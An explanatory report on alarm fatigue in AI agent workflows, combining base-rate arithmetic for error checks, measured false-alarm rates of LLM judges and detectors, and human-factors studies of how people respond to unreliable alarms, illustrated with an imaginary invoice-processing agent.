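# Alarm fatigue and false positives in AI agent workflows that report their own errors

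## What is a fail-loud agent workflow, and when is its alert false?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It queries a database, runs a command or fills in a form, reads the result and chooses the next action. The code around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds the model's input, calls the tools and keeps track of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus this harness. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, uses "workflow" for systems whose steps a programmer has set in advance and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. This report uses "agent workflow" for both, because both work through chains of steps in which an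 early error can spoil everything after it, and programmers can put checks between those steps.

An agent workflow fails loudly when a check detects an error and stops the run or raises an alert. Checks also fire when nothing is wrong, which makes the alert false. Someone has to look into each alert, and people who have investigated many false ones begin to respond late, carelessly or not at all. Hospital staff, who hear bedside alarms all day, call this alarm fatigue.

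### How a silent error travels

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to move into the folder failed and printed nothing. The agent treated the empty output as success and built the whole site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

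That delay was unusually long, but the pattern is common. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025. Two human annotators settled every label. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came at about step 16. The median window for correcting the error was a single step, which is a good reason to check at every step and not just at the end.

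A failed run often contains the evidence needed to catch the error. Wang and colleagues had an LLM label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No human checked a sample of the labels for agreement, so the percentages are rough.

An agent can also turn an error into fluent text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. In one of them, error messages from a failed request ended up in the file that supplied the next model with material for a digest. The model produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine update. Failures in this system stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

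### From "fail fast" to failing loudly

Engineers faced the same problem in ordinary software decades earlier. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, a report written at the computer maker Tandem, argued that every software module should be "fail-fast", meaning it should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". To do this, a module routinely checks all its inputs, intermediate results and outputs.

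When Gray's module stopped, though, a second copy took over and retried the operation. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software disappear on a retry. An unnecessary stop therefore did little harm, because another program received the signal and no person had to respond.

Retrying does not fix every fault an agent meets. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents ask a catalogue service how many records matched two or three conditions. The researchers had rigged the service to misapply the conditions, for instance by ignoring one, and to return a plausible number with a success code. Retrying returned the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs.

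The researchers then added an arithmetic check that the records that meet a condition and the records that do not add up to the total. Agents still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs when the check only attached a warning to the result, compared with 1.7% when the harness withheld the number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from a gate that can stop the action.

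The guarded agents avoided wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, they answered 67% of the tasks. A mistaken check also does more damage if it can stop a run. Dip and colleagues therefore let the harness withhold a value only when the failed check was exact, meaning that it tested a condition any correct service must satisfy. If the check relied on a pattern learned from too few past examples to be trusted, the harness only warned.

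### The invoice agent

An imaginary company has an agent that processes 200 supplier invoices a day, one per run. Each run has 50 steps, including reading the document, copying out the invoice lines, finding the supplier, matching the purchase order, assigning a ledger account and preparing the payment. One check follows each step, so 10,000 checks run every day.

Some of these checks are assertions, which test a stated condition, such as that the invoice lines add up to the total. Suppose the model reads a line of €1,840 as €1,340. The lines now add up to €500 less than the total, and the assertion fires correctly. The next invoice is for three items at €33.35 each plus 19% tax. The check calculates the tax on each item, rounds it to €6.34 and gets a total of €119.07. The supplier calculated the tax once, on the combined price, and billed €119.06. The agent copied every figure correctly,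 so the one-cent difference triggers a false alert.

Other checks, called cross-checks, compare the agent's result with a second source. Suppose the agent assigns an invoice to Alder Transport, but the supplier database lists the invoice's tax number under Alder Trading. The cross-check fires and prevents a payment to the wrong firm. A week later it fires on Halden Paper, which has renamed itself Halden Packaging, because the purchasing database has the new name and the accounts database still has the old one. This alert is false, since the agent had picked the right supplier and the money would have reached the right account.

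### Counting the outcomes

Every check ends in one of four ways. An error that raises an alert is a hit, and an error that raises none is a miss. An alert on a correct step is a false alarm, and the absence of an alert on a correct step is a correct silence. With invented but plausible numbers, a day at the company looks like this:

| | Step contains an error | Step is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
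| Alert | 9 hits | 100 false alarms | 109 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 9,890 correct silences | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of steps that contain an error, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The hit rate is the share of errors that raise an alert, here 9 in 10, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that raise an alert, here 100 in 9,990, or about 1%. The predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real error, here 9 in 109, or about 8%.

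In the table, the false alarm rate, the share of correct steps that trigger an alert, is only 1%, but 92% of the alerts are false because correct steps outnumber errors by 999 to 1. People sometimes call that 92% the "false alarm rate" too, so a quoted rate is ambiguous unless the source specifies what it is a percentage of.

Predictive value is also the measure that staff can observe in their own work. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people who work with an alarm learn from experience how often it is right, but do not learn its hit and false alarm rates. This seems reasonable, because a clerk who opens 109 alerts and finds nine errors can see how often an alert is right, but has no reason to count the thousands of correct steps that raised no alert.

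Real checks can be much worse than the imaginary ones. Dip and colleagues also gave the results of their arithmetic check to an LLM judge. It had a hit rate of 82.4%, the share of faulty runs it flagged, and a false alarm rate of 13.9%, the share of fault-free runs it flagged. Both rates are per run, not per step.

### What people mean by "false"

The rounding difference is a false alarm in the strict sense because the alert reports an error that doesn't exist. People also use "false" for nuisance alerts, which are correct but useless. For example, an alert may correctly report that the purchase order behind an invoice expired last week, but nobody needs to do anything because the company pays against orders for 30 days after they expire.

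Intensive care researchers make the same distinction. The literature review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* separates technically false alarms from alarms that are technically correct but clinically irrelevant. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of an alarm that correctly reports a brief drop in blood oxygen but needs no intervention.

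False alerts and correct but unnecessary alerts need different fixes. Allowing a difference of a few cents removes the false alert caused by rounding. The expired-order check works as intended, so removing its alert requires someone to decide that a recently expired order doesn't need one. Published figures often combine the two kinds. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning that they call for an intervention within a set time. The rest can include both false alarms and correct ones that required no action.

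Reviewers sometimes dispute whether an alert is correct. For example, an agent books a desk lamp under office supplies, a second model classifies it as furniture, and two accountants disagree about which is right. Even the alert about the renamed supplier is debatable, because the payment was right but a reviewer could reasonably count the outdated database entry as an error worth an alert. Such cases can't be placed in the table until the team writes a rule for them. Without a rule, the predictive value depends partly on who labels the alerts.

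Writing and applying a rule for which alerts count as false can take effort. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, four nurse scientists with doctorates judged whether heart-rhythm alarms of just six types were true or false. They followed a written protocol, took a ten-week course in reading electrocardiograms and a certification class, and met the lead investigator every week to reach agreement.

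### Error alerts and approval prompts

Much of the evidence about people and agents concerns approval prompts, a different sort of interruption. These require a person to allow an action, such as running a command or sending a payment, before the agent takes it, whether or not a check has found a fault. At the invoice company, a prompt before each payment would mean 200 interruptions a day even if the agent never made a mistake.

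A permission prompt does not report an error, so it cannot be a false alarm in the strict sense. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is not a false alarm rate, and it does not by itself prove that people approve without reading, since most of the commands were probably harmless and right to approve.

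Prompts and alerts both present a rare bad item in a long stream of harmless ones, which is the feature that matters for fatigue. But an alert gives the reader more information, because a check has already found something and can display it. Results about prompts are therefore decent evidence of how repetition affects attention, but weaker evidence of how people treat a specific warning.

### Alarm fatigue, compliance and reliance

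Alarm fatigue is a slower, less careful or absent response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. The term has no agreed definition, even in medicine. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that a good number described the phenomenon only loosely. Its working definition also includes sensory overload and emotional strain. For a team that runs agents, the response matters most because it determines whether anyone corrects the error.

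Manzey and colleagues distinguish two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is carrying on without checking when none does. A clerk who closes alerts unread has stopped complying, while one who never opens an invoice unless it raised an alert is relying on the checks completely and will not find the one miss in the table.

Reporting an error helps only if someone reads the report. In Wu's system, one component could not find a file it needed, so it switched to a mode without filtering and logged the change. No one read the log entry, and the fault lasted five days. People reading the system's output, not automated checks, eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures Wu documented, although the collection deliberately excluded any that tests had already caught. Answering alerts takes time away from this reading. At three minutes each,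 the 100 false alarms in the table take five hours of a clerk's day, which leaves little time to check the invoices that raised no alert.

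## How many of an agent's alerts will be false?

The share of alerts that are false depends on how often the agent makes errors, how many of those errors its checks catch, and how often the checks fire on correct steps. A team with rough estimates of all three can predict this share before the agent goes live.

### The base-rate calculation

Call the base rate p, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. A share p of all steps contain an error and a share h of those raise an alert, so true alerts come to hp of all steps. The other 1 − p of steps are correct, and a share f of them raise an alert anyway, so false alerts come to f(1 − p). Predictive value is true alerts divided by all alerts:

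predictive value = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the invoice agent is worse than the one in the earlier table and makes an error on 1% of its steps. Its checks catch 95% of errors and fire on 2% of correct steps. The day's 10,000 steps then contain 100 errors, of which 95 raise an alert. The other 9,900 steps produce 198 false alerts. The clerk receives 293 alerts, 32% of which are real.

Then the company switches to a better model, which makes an error on 0.1% of steps, and keeps the same checks. The model now makes 10 errors a day, and the checks catch an average of 9.5. The 9,990 correct steps produce about 200 false alerts, about as many as before. Predictive value falls to about 4.5%, so the clerk has to open an average of 22 alerts to find a real error, instead of three.

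Therefore, when an agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of the same check's alerts are false. Manzey and colleagues point out that the predictive value of any alarm falls as failures become rarer. Steps without an alert also become more trustworthy. About one in 1,900 of them contained an error with the old model, compared with about one in 19,600 with the new one.

The ratio of true to false alerts is (h / f) × p / (1 − p), where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the error rate. If p falls to a tenth of its value, f must also fall to about a tenth, here from 2% to 0.2%, to keep alerts equally believable. Raising the hit rate hardly helps. Even if the checks caught all ten errors, only 4.8% of the alerts would be real.

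The base rate can also vary widely within one system. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), the share of answers containing one ranged from 2.5% on common-sense questions to 93% on scientific ones. The check above would have a predictive value of 55% on the first group and over 99% on the second. A team should estimate p separately for each kind of step, since copying a supplier's name and choosing a ledger account probably go wrong at very different rates.

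### How false alarms add up over a run

Each run of the invoice agent has 50 steps, and each correct step has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If that chance is f, then n correct steps all stay silent with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 50 correct steps and f = 2%, that is 64%. If every alert stopped the run, nearly two-thirds of the flawless runs would stop unnecessarily. At f = 0.4% the chance is 18%, and the team would need an f of about 0.2% to get it below 10%.

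There can also be many more checks than steps. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that several rules may apply to each action, and each rule may break down into several conditions.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so a false alarm at one step doesn't make one at another step more likely. Real false alarms probably cluster. For example, one supplier's odd invoice layout could set off the checks on the total, the tax and the purchase order together. Clustering changes how many runs have false alarms, but not the average number of false alarms. If all 50 checks always fired together, only 2% of runs would have false alarms, but those runs would have 50 each. If false alarms never coincided, every run would have exactly one. Both cases average one per run, or about 200 a day.

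False alarms from generated assertions can add up quickly. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write assertions for nine LLM pipelines and tested them on about 75 labelled outputs per pipeline. They first kept every assertion that fired on no more than 25% of good outputs. For a pipeline that suggested outfits, where about 41% of the outputs were bad, 67 assertions passed this test, and together they flagged 88% of the good outputs. When the researchers applied the 25% limit to the whole set instead, the false alarm rate fell to 22%, but the share of bad outputs caught also fell, from 97% to 62%. Current models probably write better assertions than GPT-4 did, but limiting each assertion's false alarm rate still doesn't limit the combined rate to the same level.

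The hallucination detector in *The Detectability Gap* (2026) runs at 31 points while a model produces an answer. Its threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole answer at or below 30%. If the 31 checks were independent, each could have a false alarm rate of only about 1.1%. With the 30% limit, the detector caught 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three sets of factual questions.

### Alerting on any check or only when two agree

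A team that adds a second check to each step can raise an alert when either check fires or only when both do. The first rule catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The table gives the results for two checks that each have h = 95% and f = 2%, over 10,000 steps with a base rate of 0.1%.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Predictive value |
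|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Either fires, independent | 99.8% | 4.0% | 10 | 396 | 2.5% |
| Either fires, correlation 0.3 | 98.3% | 3.4% | 9.8 | 337 | 2.8% |
| Both fire, independent | 90.3% | 0.04% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Both fire, correlation 0.3 | 91.7% | 0.63% | 9.2 | 63 | 13% |

If the checks are independent, requiring both is worthwhile. False alerts drop from 200 to 4, while missed errors rise from about one every two days to about one a day. But if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, much of the benefit disappears.

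The correlated rows use a formula from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). If two checks have the same false alarm rate f and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both flag a correct step is f² + r × f(1 − f). At f = 2% and r = 0.3, the first term is 0.04% and the second is 0.59%. When false alarms are rare, nearly all of those raised by both checks come from the correlation.

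A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. The correlation between errors was 0.25 when they used the models' written answers. When they used classifiers that read the models' internal activity, it was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. These errors are misses, so the correlation between false alarms could be different. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

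Mixing model families barely reduced shared errors in these tests, from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. But the individual error rates were high, so correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. For checks with an f of 2%, the same drop in correlation would remove about a quarter of the shared false alarms, which may justify mixing families.

Requiring both checks to agree makes sense only if they can detect the same errors. An assertion on the invoice total and a lookup of the supplier's tax number test different things. A misread amount triggers only the first, so a rule requiring both would miss almost every error. For checks like these, the team has to alert when either fires and accept the false alarms from both.

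### Measured rates for judges and hallucination detectors

Researchers usually test checks on data with far more errors than an agent would make in normal use, because an ordinary sample contains too few errors to measure the hit rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items in a workload are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 then contains two defects, and missing one lowers the measured hit rate by 50 percentage points. Adding faulty items gives better estimates of h and f, but the predictive value from such a test is a poor guide to normal use until it is recalculated for the real base rate.

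*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested LLM judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which contained one planted fault. One judge saw every step and was told to check each one. Another used the same model but saw only the customer's request and the final reply. A third used a smaller model and saw every step.

For *HalluPeer* (2026), Lin, Yao and colleagues tested detectors on text where hallucinations occur at their natural rate. Two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews from the AI conference NeurIPS and found hallucinations in 20. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that they had trained on artificial examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to find wrong answers to ARC, a set of school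 science questions.

The last column of the table shows each check's predictive value, assuming 1% of items contain an error. The rates are per run, review or answer, not per step.

| Check | Items with errors in the test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Predictive value in the test | Predictive value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that saw every step (Mohammadi) | 75% | 86% | 0% | 100% | 19% to 100% |
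| Judge that saw only the reply (Mohammadi) | 75% | 61% | 33% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Smaller judge that saw every step (Mohammadi) | 75% | 99% | 100% | 75% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Lin and colleagues) | 1.7% | 85% | 0.3% | 85% | 77% |
| Trained Qwen3-32B (Lin and colleagues) | 1.7% | 100% | 22% | 7% | 4.4% |
| Internal-activity detector (*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*) | 75% | 57% | 30% | 85% | 1.9% |

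Three of these checks had a predictive value of 85% in their own tests. If only 1% of items contained errors, the predictive value would be 77% for one of them and less than 2% for the other two. The smaller judge flagged all 100 clean runs, yet its predictive value was 75%. Trained Qwen3-32B had a predictive value of 7% on the real reviews, compared with 90% and 96% on artificial test sets in which about half the reviews contained a hallucination.

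The first row has a range because zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. By a common rule of thumb, a team would need about 1,500 clean runs with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.2%.

Mohammadi also ran the step-by-step judge three times on each run and compared two rules for combining the verdicts. Alerting when any verdict flagged the run caught 36% of the promises that the agent had invented in its replies, a difficult fault to detect, while majority voting caught 16%. Alerting on any flag also raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. If 5% of runs were faulty, this would lower the share of alerts that are correct from 82% to 70%. Neither rule could catch most of the invented promises, because none of the three verdicts flagged the run in 32 of the 42 cases that majority voting missed.

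Detectors often flag harmless text that resembles an error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 13% for a detector of wrong financial figures. Six of its seven false alarms were for amounts that the model had copied correctly but written in a currency format, such as a dollar sign and a number of millions. In *MAM-AI* (2026), only 36% to 57% of a specialised detector's alerts on a medical assistant's answers were correct, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on a legal chatbot and found that 28% and 31% of their alerts were correct. Both flagged suggestions and questions as false claims.

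Results for one agent may not apply to another. Mohammadi's rule requiring certain steps in a fixed order raised no false alarms on the 100 scripted clean runs. When a model drove the agent, the same rule fired on 27 of 47 runs that the study's main rule checker had passed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it evaluates. A team should measure f on its own agent's runs, and again after changing the model.

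The 95% hit rate in the invoice example may also be too high. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic gate flagged none of the conversations. This was partly because the gate did not use the findings of the LLM judge, which often described such defects in its notes.

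### Measured rates for assertions and model agreement

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale trial in which models wrote tests meant to fail if a proposed code change introduced a bug. Almost all the failures were false alarms. Some tests required data to come back in a particular order, others simulated another part of the system incorrectly, and sometimes a server was down. Models, rules and people filtered the failures, and the team took 41 to engineers in the autumn of 2025. Eight were real bugs, a predictive value of 19.5%. The tests may still have been worthwhile, because four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures and engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false report. The result does not give a false alarm rate, because the number of changes that contained bugs is unknown.

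Becker and colleagues call the 19.5% a "true positive rate", which usually means the hit rate. *λ_A* (2026) similarly reports a "46% false positive rate" for a program that checks agents' configuration files, meaning that 23 of its 50 alerts were false. Most of the false alerts were about missing settings that were actually in the accompanying program code. Once the checker could read that code too, only one alert in 28 was false.

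The condition a check tests can matter more than who writes the check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) studied agents that prepare a database update while someone else changes the data. Without a guard, 45.5% of the updates in its scripted test were unsafe. Three guards stopped all of these. When the test made 1,600 harmless changes, a guard that fired after any change blocked every update, one that fired if the record had a new version blocked 80%, and one that tested the specific facts that made the update safe blocked none.

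For the invoice agent, this is like the difference between an alert whenever someone edits a supplier's record and an alert only when the bank details change. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the narrow check's conditions did not cover, it missed all five.

Checking the agent's answer against another model's can produce a lot of alerts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 disagreed with each Claude model on 37% to 52% of the questions, so a check that fired on every disagreement would fire that often. Some of those alerts would be false because the agent's answer was right. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) adds that when a task has several acceptable results, two models can disagree and both be right.

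Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. By chance, they would have matched about 38% of the time. A cross-check between these two models would have raised no alert on those 10 questions.

### When reviewers disagree about what is false

All these rates depend on someone knowing which items are correct. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an LLM play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Each labelled the same 125 actions by a coding agent as safe or unsafe to run without approval.

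Turan's three reviewers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It can be low even when reviewers agree on most items. In an example from Jarmak that uses the two-reviewer version of the statistic, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and give the same grade on 90. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 82, so kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44.

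The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A check that fired on exactly the 80 actions the cautious reviewer considered unsafe would have a false alarm rate of zero by that reviewer's labels. The pragmatic reviewer considered only 38 actions unsafe, so by those labels at least 42 of the same 80 alerts would be false. That is a false alarm rate of at least 48% (42 of the 87 safe actions).

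Simulated reviewers may not disagree in the way people do. Turan also deliberately chose many borderline actions, so reviewers of routine work would probably agree more. The problem is smaller for checks with a definite answer, such as whether invoice lines add up to the total, than for judgements such as which ledger account the desk lamp belongs in.

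## How often can alarms be false before people stop responding?

When people respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for the point where this effect begins by giving volunteers alarms with a known predictive value, which is the share of alarms that point to a real problem.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses, so the two tasks competed for attention. Response times were short when the warnings' predictive value was high and mostly long when it was low. At intermediate values, they formed a quick cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at predictive values of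 0.39 and above, and most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. They found that participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer, so responding slowly was a sensible way to earn money. With a larger penalty for slowness, participants would probably have kept responding quickly until the predictive value fell further.

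In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported how often people answered alarms when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and a quarter of the real problems get no response. The smaller the share of true alarms, the larger the share of real problems it misses. In the first invoice example, 9 of the day's 109 alerts were real, so a clerk who opened nine at random would find, on average,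 less than one of the nine errors.

### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of predictive values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in the first of their four experiments. They put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Each student calculated how much of a chemical to order and did quality control on containers of the finished product. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, where a green light meant the product was fine and a red light was an alarm. The student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass, and could not check whether the light was right.

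The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% in all five groups. Only the share of faulty containers differed, from about 5% in the group with a predictive value of 0.1 to about 82% in the group with 0.9. Students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the alarm was right and wrong. They then completed two blocks of 100 containers, with each block lasting about 13 minutes.

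In the second block, students answered about 16% of alarms when the predictive value was 0.1 and nearly all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. The response rate jumped between predictive values of 0.5 and 0.7. The detector was identical in each case, and students responded more because faults were more common. The invoice company's switch to a better model makes faults rarer, which would tend to lower the response rate.

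At predictive values of 0.5 and below, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students in these three groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and three answered nearly all of them. The other 16 responded to some alarms and not others, usually more often than matching would predict. For example, those in the 0.5 group answered 66%. A team that sees half of its alerts go unanswered should therefore check individual response rates to find out whether everyone is ignoring about half of the alerts or some of the staff are ignoring all of them.

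### Why ignoring alarms can be rational

Students in the chemical plant gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. At a predictive value of 0.3, answering an alarm lost an average of 0.8 points (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2), while ignoring it gained 0.8. Answering gains points on average only when more than half of the alarms are true. Below that, someone who cannot check the alarms makes the most correct decisions by ignoring them all.

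Ignoring alarms also gave students more time for the sums, which earned 1.5 points for each correct order. Students in the three groups with predictive values of 0.5 or less completed more orders than those in the other two. At 0.5, students earn the same on the containers whether they answer or ignore alarms, so the time saved makes ignoring them the better choice.

By this reckoning, the students who ignored nearly every alarm understood their situation well. Others kept answering alarms at 0.1 and 0.3 and lost points by doing so. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they settled on this compromise because they were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm.

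The cut-off is 0.5 because the payments made the two kinds of wrong decision equally costly. If ignoring a real fault had cost ten times as much as responding to a false alarm, responding would have been the better choice at any predictive value above 1/11, or about 9%. Participants also couldn't check whether an alert was real, as most people who oversee agents can. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms in their later experiments, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller.

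### False alarms also affect the quiet periods

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms do two kinds of harm besides wasting the time someone spends dismissing them. Designers usually set alarms to be sensitive because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, which they expect to waste a little time at worst.

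The researchers had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The others had an aid that spoke an alert, and they were told what kind of mistakes it would make. One version was always right. Another missed 32 of the 40 trials in which the gauge left its range. A third caught all 40 but also raised false alarms in 32 of the other 40. Both faulty versions were right in 60% of trials.

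The table shows how well each group did on the gauge. A higher detection score (d′) means people were better at telling failures from normal readings.

| Aid | Predictive value of its alerts | Average time to report a failure | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

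Students whose aid raised false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. In this study, the cry-wolf effect was mainly a delay in responding to true alarms. Students who had received false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true ones, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose aid was always right. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower students were checking the gauge before answering.

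The false alarms also reduced reliance, the willingness to carry on without checking when no alert sounds. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students whose aid gave many false alarms but never missed a failure had no reason to watch the gauge during this time. They still tracked worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because the gauge took some of their attention. The aid prone to misses also lowered reliance, but it did not slow responses to the alerts it gave.

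One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole system more. Another is that frequent sounds are disruptive in themselves. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested an aid whose false alarms and misses were equally easy to notice. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it.

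Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but not at all when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were right in both cases. Making the green cues less accurate did not affect how students responded to red ones. The visibility of the mistakes cannot easily explain this difference. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them more cautious when the system reports no problem.

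An invoice clerk who receives many false alerts may therefore start rechecking invoices that had no alert. With the better model, nearly all of those rechecks would turn up no errors.

By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) concluded in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. They had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert warned of possible collisions. In one experiment, the basic version of the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the next, a more sensitive version missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the sensitive alert, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately.

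The two findings are compatible if the share of alarms that are correct matters more than the number of false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe's sensitive alert was still right 72% of the time it sounded, down from 78%, because more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the share fell from 100% to 56%. Agent errors are usually much rarer than the problems in either experiment, so making a check more sensitive may add hundreds of false alerts for each extra error it catches.

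### The 70% figure

Writers on automation often quote a rule from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon that an alarm or other diagnostic aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the rule and repeat the analysis with different methods.

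Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

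Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including correct silences, not the share of alerts that are true. The invoice checks easily meet the 70% rule because 98% of their judgements are correct, nearly all of them silences. Yet with the better model, only 4.5% of their alerts are true.

The rule also concerns performance, not whether people respond. An aid can improve results even if most of its alerts are false. In an artificial visual search task in Rein and colleagues' data, only 23% of an aid's alerts were right, yet students did much better with the aid than without it. They had no other task at the same time, so following up false alerts was less of a burden.

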